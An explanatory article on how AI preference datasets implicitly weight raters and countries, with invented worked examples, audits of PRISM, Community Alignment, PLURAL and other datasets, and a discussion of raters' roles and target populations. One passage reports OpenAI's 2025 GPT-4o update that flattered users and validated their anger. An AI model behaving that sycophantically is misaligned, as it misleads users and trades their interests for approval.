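# Whose preferences count, and how much, in AI feedback data

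## What a weight is, and why every preference dataset has one

Preference data are records of which of two or more answers from an AI model a person judged better. Developers use them to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, most often through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who judge the answers are called raters, and one judgment between two answers to the same prompt is called a comparison. Raters often disagree, so a developer who trains one model for everybody has to combine their judgments into a single training signal. A weight is the share of influence that a comparison, a rater or a group of raters has on that signal. The weights in a dataset add up to one, so giving one group more influence leaves less for the others.

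### What the data contain and who supplies them

A typical record holds the prompt, the candidate answers and a label for the preferred one, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026). Sana, Wu and Wells note in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) that public preference datasets rarely include detailed demographic information on raters, and without it nobody can work out how much influence each group had.

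Developers ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. The preferred answer may still be bad or even incorrect. Some interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, on a scale of five or eight steps. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers usually keep only which answer was preferred, so a weak preference counts as much as a strong one.

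Raters come from several groups. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 95 papers. Almost all of the 50 that used human feedback to steer large language models relied on crowdworkers, whom researchers hire online for small tasks. At least 13 relied on their own authors for jobs such as writing prompts or evaluating outputs, and a few used data from Reddit or Stack Overflow, whose users became raters without knowing it. Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the data for today's most popular models. Ordinary users also contribute when a chatbot shows them two answers side by side or offers a thumbs-up button.

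AI models now supply many of the judgments. Lambert puts the 2026 price of a comparison at about a dollar or more from a human and less than a cent from an AI judge. The question of influence remains, because somebody still has to write the principles that the AI judge applies. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that such a list of principles is itself the product of combining people's preferences.

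### How comparisons train a model

In RLHF the developer first trains a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. This is usually a language model with a small addition that lets it give a single score to any answer to a prompt. For each comparison in the dataset, the training procedure scores both answers and converts the difference into a predicted probability that a rater will choose the first. The probability is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if the first answer leads by one point, and 88% if it leads by two. Statisticians call this conversion the Bradley–Terry model. The procedure then adjusts the reward model, over many rounds, so that it assigns higher probability to the choices raters made.

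The next step is reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the model drifts from its starting version.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, uses the same comparisons without a separate reward model. It keeps a frozen copy of the starting model. For each comparison, it measures how much more likely the model in training is than the copy to write each of the two answers. It then changes the model to widen the gap between these measurements in favor of the preferred answer.

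The two methods hardly differ in how much influence they give each rater. In their standard form, both average over comparisons and have no term for the rater, so someone who supplied 100 comparisons is counted 100 times in the average. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) states that preferences that occur more often dominate the training gradient, the combined push that the data exert on the model at each step.

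An episode at OpenAI suggests how much relative influence can matter. In April 2025 the company released a GPT-4o update trained with an extra reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) concluded that the company's changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding such behavior back. Because OpenAI blamed several changes, the case does not isolate the effect of user ratings, and the weights involved applied to sources of reward rather than to people.

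### Unweighted data are weighted data

A preference dataset has weights even if nobody set them. If one rater supplies 50 comparisons, another supplies five, and the developer trains on all 55 without adjusting them, the first rater has ten times the influence of the second. A person's or group's implicit weight is the share of influence they have because of how the developer collected the data. In an unadjusted dataset, a group's implicit weight is its share of the comparisons.

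People who build statistical indices faced the same problem long ago. An index of national competitiveness, for example, combines dozens of measures into one score, and its makers often weight the measures equally to avoid a choice. The European Commission's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* warns that "equal weighting does not mean 'no weights'". If an index has eight measures of the economy and two of health, equal weights on the measures make the economy count four times as much as health. In a preference dataset, comparisons are like the measures, and countries or other groups of raters are like the themes of economy and health.

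AI developers have already corrected for one version of this. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, raters ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six comparisons and a ranking of nine yields 36, so prompts with long rankings would have dominated the training. Lambert explains that OpenAI averaged the comparisons within each prompt, which gave every prompt equal weight and made the reward model less prone to overfitting. This didn't correct for some raters ranking more prompts than others.

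### Four ways of counting the same answers

The main weighting schemes are easiest to tell apart if one imagines a training procedure that draws comparisons at random, one at a time.

Under per-session weighting, the procedure draws from all the comparisons together. A session is one occasion on which a rater uses a model and leaves feedback. If each session yields one comparison, every comparison counts equally, so frequent raters count for more. Under per-person weighting, the procedure first draws a rater, with equal chances for everyone who contributed, and then draws one of that rater's comparisons. Sana and colleagues do this by dividing each rater's contribution by the number of comparisons that rater supplied, and call the result "one person, one voice".

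Per-country weighting adds a first step, in which the procedure draws a country, with equal chances for each. It then draws a rater from that country, then a comparison. Per-capita weighting keeps the same steps but makes each country's chance proportional to its population, so that every member of the target population, the people whose preferences the dataset should represent, counts the same. Two other schemes need more information or a further choice. Degressive proportionality gives larger countries more weight than smaller ones but less per inhabitant, so it falls between per-country and per-capita weighting. Stake weighting counts people in proportion to how much the decision affects them.

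An invented example shows how much the four basic schemes can differ. Three countries, called Large, Middle and Small, supply comparisons of two answers, X and Y, to a single question.

| Country | Population | Raters | Comparisons | Comparisons per rater | Raters who prefer X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1,000 million | 200 | 1,000 | 5 | 30% |
| Middle | 100 million | 600 | 8,400 | 14 | 70% |
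| Small | 10 million | 200 | 600 | 3 | 60% |
| Total | 1,110 million | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 | |

Each rater always gives the same verdict. Within a country, a rater's preference is unrelated to how many comparisons they supply, so if 30% of the raters in Large prefer X, X wins 30% of the comparisons from there.

Counting per session, X wins 300 comparisons in Large (30% of 1,000), 5,880 in Middle (70% of 8,400) and 360 in Small (60% of 600). That makes 6,540 out of 10,000, or 65.4%.

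If each rater counts once, X has the support of 600 of the 1,000 raters (60 in Large, 420 in Middle and 120 in Small), or 60.0%.

Counting per country, the result is the plain average of 30%, 70% and 60%, or 53.3%.

In the per-capita count, each country's raters represent its inhabitants. By this count, 300 million people in Large, 70 million in Middle and 6 million in Small support X. That is 376 million out of 1,110 million, or 33.9%.

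| Scheme | Weight of Large | Weight of Middle | Weight of Small | Support for X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per session | 10.0% | 84.0% | 6.0% | 65.4% |
| Per person | 20.0% | 60.0% | 20.0% | 60.0% |
| Per country | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 53.3% |
| Per capita | 90.1% | 9.0% | 0.9% | 33.9% |

X wins under the first three schemes and loses by almost two to one under the fourth, although nobody's preferences changed. All four results are weighted averages of the same three percentages, so no choice of country weights can put support for X below 30% or above 70%. The winner depends mostly on Large's weight. X wins if Large has less than a third of the total weight and loses if Large has more than half, however the other two countries share the rest.

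The schemes don't always disagree this much. Per-session and per-person results differ only when raters who supply many comparisons hold different views from those who supply few. In the example, Middle's raters supply the most comparisons per person and favor X the most, which creates a gap of 5.4 points. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) computed its summary statistics first with every pair of answers counting equally and then with every rater counting equally, and the results differed by less than one point in each category.

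When a change in weights reverses the majority, training can magnify the reversal. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that RLHF and DPO greatly overrepresent the majority preference when people disagree, and gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range for the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Within that range, the magnification is smallest at 0.1. At that strength, if the starting model is equally likely to give either answer and training reaches its theoretical optimum, per-session support of 65.4% for X produces a model that answers X about 99.8% of the time, while per-capita support of 33.9% produces one that answers X about 0.1% of the time.

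### Who is asked, how much each answer counts, and how the answers combine

A weighting scheme is one of three choices that shape the result. The other two are whom to recruit as raters and the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns many judgments into one signal. Writers often treat weighting as part of one of these. Sana and colleagues trace "whose values" a model learns to the makeup of the rater pool and to the aggregation rule. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a Stanford course, treats weighting as part of aggregation. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) separates which people give input, what kind of feedback they give and how developers combine it. Separating weights from recruitment and the aggregation rule is useful because a developer can change any one of the three without changing the others.

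Recruitment affects the result before any weights are applied. If the developer in the example recruited another 600 raters in Large, who split between X and Y as the first 200 did, per-person support for X would drop from 60.0% to 48.75%, and X would lose its majority under the same weighting scheme. The per-country and per-capita results would not change. The developer can change the weights after collecting the data, without recruiting more raters, but weights cannot supply views that nobody collected, so if Small had no raters, no weight could represent its people's views.

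The aggregation rule matters once there are more than two answers. Suppose five raters with equal weights rank three answers. Three raters rank them A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. A beats B and C by three votes to two each, so the Copeland rule, which counts majority victories, picks A. The Borda rule scores each answer by its average share of support against the others. A averages 60%, with 60% against both B and C. B averages 70%, with 40% against A and 100% against C, so Borda picks B, which no rater ranks last.

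Developers choose between rules like these whether or not they think of it as voting. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues that every method of learning from preferences contains a collective decision rule. Halpern and colleagues present the proof that standard reward-model training ranks answers as Borda does, given unlimited comparisons and a reward model flexible enough to fit them. They add that many developers first reduce the judgments on each pair of answers to a majority verdict, which turns the rule into Copeland's. This step also discards the size of the majority. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes passing the reward model a yes or no from passing it the percentage who said yes. In the three-country example, a yes or no would record 65.4% and 53.3% as the same win for X. With only two answers, though, Borda and Copeland always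 agree on the winner, so once the raters have answered, the weights alone decide between X and Y.

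## Finding the weights a dataset already has

A developer who wants to set weights deliberately must first find the weights the data already have. An audit does this by counting who supplied the comparisons and checking the result against the target population. The arithmetic is simple, and most of the difficulty comes from missing records.

### The audit procedure

An audit has four steps:

1. Count the comparisons from each rater and from each country (or other group), and count the raters in each group separately.
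2. Divide each group's share of the comparisons by its share of the target population. The result is the group's overrepresentation ratio.
3. Report what share of the comparisons came from the most active raters, for example the top 10%.
4. List what the data cannot show because nobody recorded it.

A ratio of 1 means a group's influence matches its size. In the three-country example, Middle supplies 84.0% of the comparisons and has 9.0% of the people, so its ratio is 9.3. Small's ratio is 6.7 and Large's is 0.11. Dividing one group's ratio by another's compares the influence of their individual members. A person in Middle has 84 times the influence of a person in Large.

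The first step is to count both participants and annotations, because raters in different places may contribute at different rates. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) presents a dataset of value judgments from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Singapore has the most participants, 342 of 924 (37%). China has the most annotations, 2,047 of 6,402 (32%), while Singapore has 1,874 (29%). Participants averaged 9.7 annotations in China and 5.5 in Singapore. Training on the annotations without reweighting them would therefore give China the most weight, although an auditor who counted only people would conclude that Singapore had it.

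The table in *Chain of Alignment* (2024) is a useful model for the second step. It lists each group's share of US adults, its share of the sample and the gap between them. The researchers matched the sample to the population on gender, age and political party, but it was still skewed on other traits. Protestants are 46% of US adults but were 31% of the sample, a gap of 15 points. People with a middle-school education or less are 10% of adults but were 1% of the sample, a gap of nine points. Although the gap was larger for Protestants, they had two thirds of their proportional influence, while the least educated had only a tenth. Small groups can lose nearly all their influence without producing a large gap, so an audit should also report the ratio of each group's sample share to its population share.

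What an auditor can find out depends on which records the collector kept. A full audit needs a rater identifier on every comparison and a profile for every identifier. With identifiers alone, an auditor can measure how concentrated the contributions are, but can't tell which groups they came from. Some developers instead ran an anonymous survey of their raters. The survey describes the pool, but its answers can't be linked to the comparisons, so a group that makes up half the pool could have supplied almost any share of the data.

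### PRISM: broad coverage, with half the raters in two countries

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants, and linked each person's ratings to a detailed profile. The participants were born in 75 countries and lived in 38. In the US and the UK, they used samples matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere, they ran separate studies for each country, capped at 100 places each, with quotas meant to give each world region similar numbers.

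About 69% of the eligible workers on Prolific, who had to speak fluent English and live in the country of their birth, were in the US or the UK. Every eligible worker in Africa was in South Africa. The quotas reduced the share of participants living in the US and the UK to 48%, but they couldn't include people who weren't on the platform.

The shares also depend on how the auditor assigns people to countries. By birth, the US and the UK account for 42% of participants instead of 48%. Nineteen participants were born in Nigeria, nine in India and four in China, but no participant lived in any of those countries. If the target population is defined by current residence, all three countries have a weight of zero. Language also limits the dataset, since about 99% of its text is in English.

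An audit would also show that 104 of the 1,500 participants appear in the demographic tables but supplied no comparisons, because they filled in the survey and never talked to a model. The other 1,396 contributed fairly equally, because the researchers asked each for six conversations. The median participant supplied 19 comparisons, counting each turn of a conversation as one.

Raters' weights depend on whether comparisons are counted by turn or by pair. In PRISM's opening turns, people rated up to four answers, which make up to six pairs. In later turns they rated two, which make one pair. Suppose one rater has six conversations of two turns each, another has six of ten turns, and every opening turn has four answers. Counted by turn, they supply 12 and 60 comparisons, so the second rater has five times the influence of the first. If the developer splits every turn into pairs, they supply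 42 and 90, and the factor drops to about two. An audit should therefore count whatever unit the training procedure will average over.

Published counts are enough to calculate one overrepresentation ratio, that of the UK in PRISM, with all adults in the UK and the US as the target population. PRISM's raters contributed fairly equally, so shares of raters can approximate shares of comparisons.

- Of the 726 participants living in the two countries, 340 lived in the UK and 386 in the US. The UK's share is 340 ÷ 726 = 46.8%.
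- The adult populations that Kirk and colleagues use are 47,204,870 for the UK and 298,477,760 for the US. The UK's share is 47,204,870 ÷ 345,682,630 = 13.7%.
- The UK's overrepresentation ratio is 46.8 ÷ 13.7 = 3.4.

The same calculation gives the US a ratio of 0.62, so a British adult has between five and six times the influence of an American one. But the US population figure looks too high, since the 2020 census counted about 258 million adults. With that number, the UK's ratio falls to 3.0, and a British adult has just under five times the influence of an American. An audit should report the source of its population figures along with the result.

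The ratios change much more when the target is the whole world. The US has about 4% of the world's people and the UK less than 1%, so their ratios are about 6 and more than 25. The researchers wanted enough people in each country to study both populations in depth, and equal samples are a sensible way to do that. The imbalance becomes a problem if someone pools the data to train a model for everybody.

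### Community Alignment and PLURAL

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a dataset that Meta released with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in five countries. In each comparison, a rater picks the best of four answers. Raters completed a median of 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. Of the comparisons, 66% are not in English.

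India supplied 33.1% of the raters, Brazil 19.5%, the US 18.7%, Italy 14.7% and France 14.0%. India has roughly two thirds of the five countries' combined population, so its share of the raters is about half its share of the population. Italy has less than 3% of the population, and its share of the raters is about five times that.

These are shares of raters, because the researchers' demographic tables break down people, not comparisons, by country. The data are public and record who made each choice, so an auditor can count the comparisons from each country. Two published figures suggest that the shares would be similar. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) trained models on parts of Community Alignment. They report 53,988 training examples for India and 32,648 for Brazil after preprocessing, or about 45 per Indian rater and 46 per Brazilian rater. For the US, the share of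 comparisons must be less than 34%, because 34% of all comparisons are in English and some of those come from India.

Contributions in Community Alignment are not very concentrated. The most active rater completed 249 conversations, almost ten times the median. Conversations had at most four turns, so this person supplied no more than 996 comparisons, or 0.4% of the dataset.

Balance within countries was harder to achieve. Zhang and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of men and women, but 69% of the Indian raters were men and 30% were women, which is 1.4 times the target share for men and 0.6 times the target share for women. People over 55 often needed help with the software by video call, and their difficulties led to incomplete or late work. Every rater also needed some English, because the instructions were in English and the company's auditors had to read the raters' explanations. People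 who speak no English therefore have no weight, even though most of the comparisons are in other languages.

To correct the skew, the researchers ran a second round of recruitment and then selected 2,215 raters who roughly match each country's targets for age, gender and ethnicity. This also changed the balance between countries. Brazil's share of raters rose from 19.5% to 26.0%, and France's fell from 14.0% to 10.2%. A developer who switches to the balanced subset to fix the gender skew among raters in India would also give Brazil more influence and France less, perhaps without noticing.

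PLURAL has equal country weights by design. Agarwal and colleagues started from the Integrated Values Survey, which asked nationally representative samples in 92 countries about their values. They chose 20 countries and drew 100 respondents from each, in proportion to the country's mix of sex, age and education. AI models then turned each respondent's survey answers into prompts with a preferred and a dispreferred reply. Each country has 5% of the respondents and close to 5% of the data. Because Iceland and India each have 100 respondents, training a single model on the whole dataset would give an Icelander more than 3,000 times the influence of an Indian. The researchers trained a separate model for each country they tested, so the weights between countries didn't affect their results.

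The total size of PLURAL also needs checking. The procedure produces five comparisons for each of 41 groups of survey questions, or 205 per respondent. For 2,000 respondents that makes 410,000, but the researchers report roughly 500,000. An auditor would count the rows in the released files before relying on either number.

### The early laboratory and volunteer datasets

The datasets behind the first RLHF-trained assistants came from far fewer people. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes hiring about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI for InstructGPT. A screening test measured how well candidates recognized harmful content and how sensitive they were to the preferences of different demographic groups. More than 96% of the data was in English. The paper's description of the data collection does not include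 the number of comparisons each contractor made.

Kirk and colleagues compiled what is known about this pool and several others. Only 19 of the 40 InstructGPT contractors answered the demographic survey. Of those who gave a country, 22% lived in the Philippines, 22% in Bangladesh and 17% in the US. This pool does not fit well with the common assumption that American views dominated the early data, although OpenAI wrote the instructions and chose who passed the test. An earlier OpenAI project fits the assumption better. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reported that, in an optional survey, its raters were more likely to be White and American.

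Nine of the 19 InstructGPT survey respondents were men. Answers from the other 21 contractors are missing, so the pool could have been anywhere from 22.5% male, if none of them were men, to 75% male, if all of them were. The share of comparisons that came from men could lie outside this range, because some contractors may have worked much more than others.

Roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues invited US-based workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk to chat with a model and choose between its answers. The researchers reviewed the prolific workers, mainly by judging how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and kept working with the ones they liked. They also tried workers from other countries and concluded from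 spot checks, without a systematic study, that the quality was considerably lower.

According to later accounts, 28 of the 115 raters formed the core group. If those 28 supplied 80% of the data, each had on average 12 times the influence of each of the other 87. Zhang and colleagues count 169,352 comparisons in the dataset, so each core member would have supplied about 4,800 on average. All 28 lived in the US, and none was 55 or older. The researchers dropped comparisons where the rater had only the weakest preference and treated the rest as "of equal weight". The public version doesn't identify raters, so nobody outside the company can count how many comparisons each one supplied. PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from Peking University, is similar in this respect, with about 170,000 comparisons from 28 raters.

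OpenAssistant did the opposite and invited volunteers. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), more than 13,000 people contributed in 35 languages. The review lists the main languages as English (50%), German (20%) and Spanish (10%), while Zhang and colleagues describe the data as mostly English and Spanish. Counting the released messages by language would resolve the discrepancy.

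The volunteers behind *OpenAssistant Conversations* were numerous but hard to describe. Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues (2023) announced a survey on the project's Discord channel and received 270 answers, from about 2% of contributors. Most respondents were men. The researchers expected active contributors to be more likely to respond, which would bias an estimate of who the volunteers were. This bias might matter less for an estimate of the weights, since active contributors supply more of the data. But the survey answers aren't linked to contributions, so nobody can tell how accurate either estimate would be.

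The table sets the six datasets side by side. Country figures are shares of raters, not of comparisons.

| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons | Where the raters are | Comparisons per rater | Main gap in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,396 active, of 1,500 recruited | 27,172 | US 26%, UK 23%, 36 other countries 51% | Median 19 | Almost nothing in languages other than English |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | India 33%, Brazil 20%, US 19%, Italy 15%, France 14% | Median 67 | People who speak no English |
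| PLURAL | 2,000 survey respondents | About 500,000, written by AI models | 20 countries, 5% each | 205 by the stated procedure | Whether respondents would prefer the answers chosen for them |
| Anthropic helpful-and-harmless | 115 | 169,352 | Core group of 28 all in the US | Core group supplied about 80% | Which rater made which comparison |
| InstructGPT | About 40 | — | Philippines 22%, Bangladesh 22%, US 17% of survey respondents | — | Demographics of 21 contractors |
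| OpenAssistant | Over 13,000 | — | 35 languages | — | Demographics of about 98% of contributors |

The number of raters is a poor guide to how evenly influence is spread among them. PRISM has fewer than half as many active raters as Community Alignment, but they contributed more similar amounts because PRISM set a fixed quota of conversations. Raters who make equal numbers of comparisons can still have unequal influence if the answers are too similar for some of them to express what they want. Zhang and colleagues documented this problem in PRISM.

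### Where the weights go when an AI model labels the data

If an AI model chooses the preferred answers, counting raters no longer shows whose preferences the data reflect. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* argues that this method shifts decisions from the people who contribute data to the judge model and the people who prompt it. An audit has to trace the influence on the data back to the people who prompt the judge model.

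The person who writes the judge's principles has the most direct control. If the principles favor brief answers, every label in the dataset will lean that way, and one writer's taste will count as much as thousands of human verdicts would. Principles leave many cases open, and in those cases the judge's verdicts depend on its training. That training probably included preference data with its own implicit weights, which the new dataset inherits. Developers may also calibrate a judge by comparing its verdicts with a set of human ones and adjusting its instructions until the two agree more often. The people who gave those verdicts then influence every label, even if there were only a few of them.

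A calibration set can also carry over the imbalances of the pool it comes from. Suppose the developer in the three-country example draws 100 of the 10,000 comparisons at random to calibrate a judge. About 84 will come from Middle. If the judge then labels a million new comparisons, Middle's raters will have shaped most of those labels, although none of the new records includes a country.

To test what training methods could learn from PRISM, Zhang and colleagues discarded the raters' verdicts and had GPT-4o pick the answers that better matched a given set of values, such as traditional or secular-rational ones, according to a written definition. The prompts still came from PRISM's 1,396 participants, but the participants' preferences no longer affected the labels. That influence passed to whoever wrote the definition and to the researchers, who labeled 120 comparisons by hand to check the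 judge. GPT-4o agreed with those labels 86% of the time for one pair of values and 78% for another.

PLURAL is a mixed case. Each label starts from a real person's survey answers, but those people never saw the prompts or replies, and others made decisions on their behalf. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the survey's 59 groups of questions by whether they concern how people ought to behave, and kept 41. Two of the researchers did this sorting independently and agreed on about 80% of the groups. Three AI models then invented the situations and wrote the arguments for each side.

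Some information about the respondents may have been lost between the original survey answers and the generated text. A classifier could tell which of five countries a respondent came from 89% of the time using the survey answers and 78% using the generated text, compared with 20% for guessing. The two tests represent the respondents differently, so the drop isn't a clean measure of the loss, but the results do indicate that most of the differences between countries survived.

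Another approach is to have an AI model imitate each rater. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) invited PRISM's participants back after two years, and 530 of them compared four models. The researchers then had GPT-4o imitate each of the 530 from their profiles and repeat the tasks. The simulated raters ranked the models in roughly the same order overall. On individual judgments, they matched the real people far less well than those people matched themselves, and they were much more like one another than the real people were. An answer's position also swayed them more. A dataset built this way, with one simulated rater per person, would look perfectly balanced in an audit but would underrepresent people with unusual views.

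Many datasets will mix human and AI labels, and AI labels are cheaper. If a developer adds 90,000 AI-labeled comparisons to the 10,000 human ones in the example and counts them all equally, the AI judge has 90% of the total weight and the human raters have 10%. Middle's share falls from 84% to 8.4%. The audit should list the judge as a separate contributor and name the model and version, the people who wrote its instructions, and the source and makeup of any calibration set.

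### What developers disclose

Meta's account of Community Alignment is the most detailed developer disclosure from 2025 or 2026 among the documents discussed here. It gives the number of raters in each country, their age, gender, ethnicity, education and political leanings, their pay (from $28 to $90 an hour), and the text of their instructions. Zhang and colleagues also report removing more than 350 raters who repeatedly failed quality checks. Such removals also affect the weights, since the rejected raters may differ from the rest in language, age or familiarity with the software.

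The disclosure concerns a research dataset, so users can't learn from it whose judgments trained Meta's chatbot. OpenAI's 2025 explanation of its sycophantic GPT-4o update dealt with a real product, but nobody can work out from it how much weight a country or type of user had.

In their 2020 and 2022 papers, OpenAI and Anthropic described the raters whose judgments had trained the models they were reporting on, though the descriptions came from small surveys. None of the 2025 and 2026 documents discussed here does the same for a chatbot now on the market. An outsider can calculate implicit weights for the public research datasets, but doing so for commercial models requires counts that only the developer can supply. Most of these counts would fit in a short table without revealing anyone's identity: comparisons and raters per country, the share of comparisons from the most active tenth of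 raters, and the share labeled by AI.

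## Deciding what raters are for and which population they stand for

To judge a set of weights, we need to know what role the raters play and whom they represent. An overrepresentation ratio of 3.4 for British raters, for example, is a serious fault in some datasets and unimportant in others. If a company hires raters to apply its own rules, their nationality matters only if it affects how well they do that. If the raters are meant to speak for the public, the company has to say which public, because the ratio depends on the population they are compared with.

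### The three roles of a rater

Raters can extend the designers' own judgment, supply evidence, or hold authority over the result. Coyne distinguishes these three roles and finds that developers rarely say which one they have in mind.

In the extension role, raters judge each case as the designers would if they had the time. The designers should pick people who tend to agree with them, and they can overrule any verdict they think is wrong. Disagreement between raters is noise, since two raters who give opposite verdicts can't both match the designers. Population weights are unnecessary because the target is the opinion of a few people at the company. InstructGPT came close to using raters this way. Its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cutoff when choosing contractors. The share of contractors who lived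 in the Philippines therefore tells us little about whose values OpenAI was trying to capture, although the contractors still had to use their own judgment in cases the instructions didn't cover.

Ratings can be evidence about a fact or about a community's opinions, and the two call for different weights. For a fact, the developer should select people who are likely to know the answer. Disagreement means that somebody is wrong, and a majority vote can be a good way to settle the question. If 101 raters each have a 60% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right about 2% of the time, so adding more ill-informed raters makes the result worse. The best weights depend on the raters' accuracy, not on the populations of their countries. With independent errors, a rater who is right with probability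 *p* should get a weight proportional to the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). A rater who is right 90% of the time then gets 5.4 times the weight of one who is right 60% of the time, and a rater who does no better than a coin toss gets no weight.

Some facts are easier to see from certain positions in life. Coyne notes that people outside a group often can't anticipate how a decision will harm it. A developer looking for possible harms therefore needs a wide range of raters, but each group's share of the raters doesn't have to match its share of the population.

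To find out what a community thinks, the developer needs a representative sample of it, or raters who are unusually good at judging what others think. Disagreement is part of the finding, so the developer should record the percentage on each side instead of a majority verdict. Population weights make sense here, as in an opinion poll, because without them the estimate describes the pool of raters rather than the community.

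In the authority role, raters' verdicts bind the developer because of who the raters are. Coyne argues that a lone rater lacks this authority, but a random and representative group might have it, somewhat like a small legislature, if the developer agrees to accept its decisions. Citizens' panels drawn by lot rest on a similar idea. Disagreement among raters is legitimate and calls for a fair way of deciding. Coyne treats majority rule as the usual starting point, especially when people vote on many issues and those who lose one vote can win another. Each member of the population should normally count equally, and any extra weight for a minority needs a moral argument.

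A company can't claim that its raters represent the public while removing those who disagree with its staff. Coyne warns that such a company may seem to have handed over responsibility for its product's behavior when it has kept control. A rater given a vague instruction, such as to pick the more "harmless" answer, may try to guess company policy, judge the facts or express a personal view, and the dataset will mix all of these.

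Coyne therefore recommends collecting separate judgments for separate qualities, such as accuracy and tone, with raters and weights to suit each. This costs more, and somebody still has to decide how to weigh accuracy against tone. Coyne replies that the same three roles apply to that decision, so the developer would have to choose one of them there too.

### A dose, a joke and an election

Suppose, in the three-country example, X gives the correct maximum dose of a painkiller and Y gives double that dose. Support for X was 65.4% per session and 33.9% per capita, but neither number is evidence of which dose is safe. Training with per-capita weights would push the model toward the dangerous answer. The developer should ask pharmacists or doctors and weight them by their accuracy on questions with known answers. Ordinary users can still judge which of two correct answers is easier to follow.

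If raters choose the less offensive of two jokes, X and Y, Coyne would treat their choices as evidence about community standards. The developer then needs to know where people will use the model. Raters in Large choose X 30% of the time and those in Middle 70% of the time. If the product is sold only in Middle, only Middle's raters should count. If it is sold in all three countries, the pooled figure of 33.9% is close to opinion in Large but far from opinion in the other two. If the model can adapt to the user's country, the developer should keep the three estimates separate.

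Population weights can also describe public opinion accurately without settling what a developer should do. Suppose a joke targets a minority that makes up 5% of a country. If 80% of the minority and 10% of everyone else find it offensive, the national figure is 13.5%. A developer could reasonably decide that the 80% matters more than the national figure. Coyne allows for further weighting by group in such cases, but that goes beyond estimating public opinion and needs its own justification.

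Coyne's example of political controversy is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Coyne accepts that the question has a factual answer but recommends the authority role, because refusing raises questions of democratic legitimacy. It is safer to split the question in two. Joe Biden won the election, and no weighting of raters can change that. Whether a chatbot should volunteer its views on political disputes, or present several positions when people disagree about values, is better suited to a binding public decision.

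Even there, the case for giving the public authority isn't conclusive. Coyne acknowledges that companies have an interest in how their products speak, and that keeping decisions with the company makes it clear whom to blame for harm. But then a few designers would be deciding for a very large number of people. If the developer does give the public authority, it has to choose whether "the public" means Americans, the model's users or some larger group.

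### Four possible populations

Users are the easiest population to reach. *Constraining Participation* (2024) notes that people have long appeared in training data without being asked, and that ChatGPT's feedback features gave users a more active and voluntary way to take part. Users know the product from real use, but they have also chosen to use it. In *Who is the public?* (2026), Dai describes an August 2026 workshop in Berkeley on public feedback for AI, where the computer scientist Emma Pierson presented poll results on attitudes to AI. In those results, AI experts and Claude users were generally positive, while a demographically representative sample of Americans was generally negative. A developer deciding how a chatbot should talk about AI could get opposite answers from its users and from the wider population.

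Per-capita weighting, which counts everyone equally, can give opposite results depending on whether the target population is users or residents. Suppose an AI assistant has 30 million users in Large, 60 million in Middle and 6 million in Small, and that users in each country hold the same views as other residents. X then has the support of 9 million users in Large, 42 million in Middle and 3.6 million in Small, or 56.9% of the 96 million users. Among all residents, its support is 33.9%.

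If the model affects public life in the countries it serves, their citizens or residents are the natural choice. In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) had 1,000 demographically representative Americans submit and rank statements about making AI safe for the public. OpenAI agreed to consider the results and respond to them, but it did not agree to be bound by them, so in Coyne's terms the participants were a source of evidence.

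Samples like this include people who don't use AI, but they have other weaknesses. Dai reports that academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 US states. The workshop's participants were unsure how this affects who signs up. Surveys give researchers more control over what they ask, but researchers observe people in less natural settings.

A third option is everyone the system affects. The legal scholar Michele Gilman, quoted in Data & Society's *Databite No. 155*, defines public participation as giving influence to the people "most likely to be affected". They can include many people who never use the product. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) lists the loved ones of ChatGPT users, patients whose doctors use AI to take notes, and people whose loan applications an algorithm assesses.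 A comparison dataset built from users' clicks gives no weight to the non-users among them.

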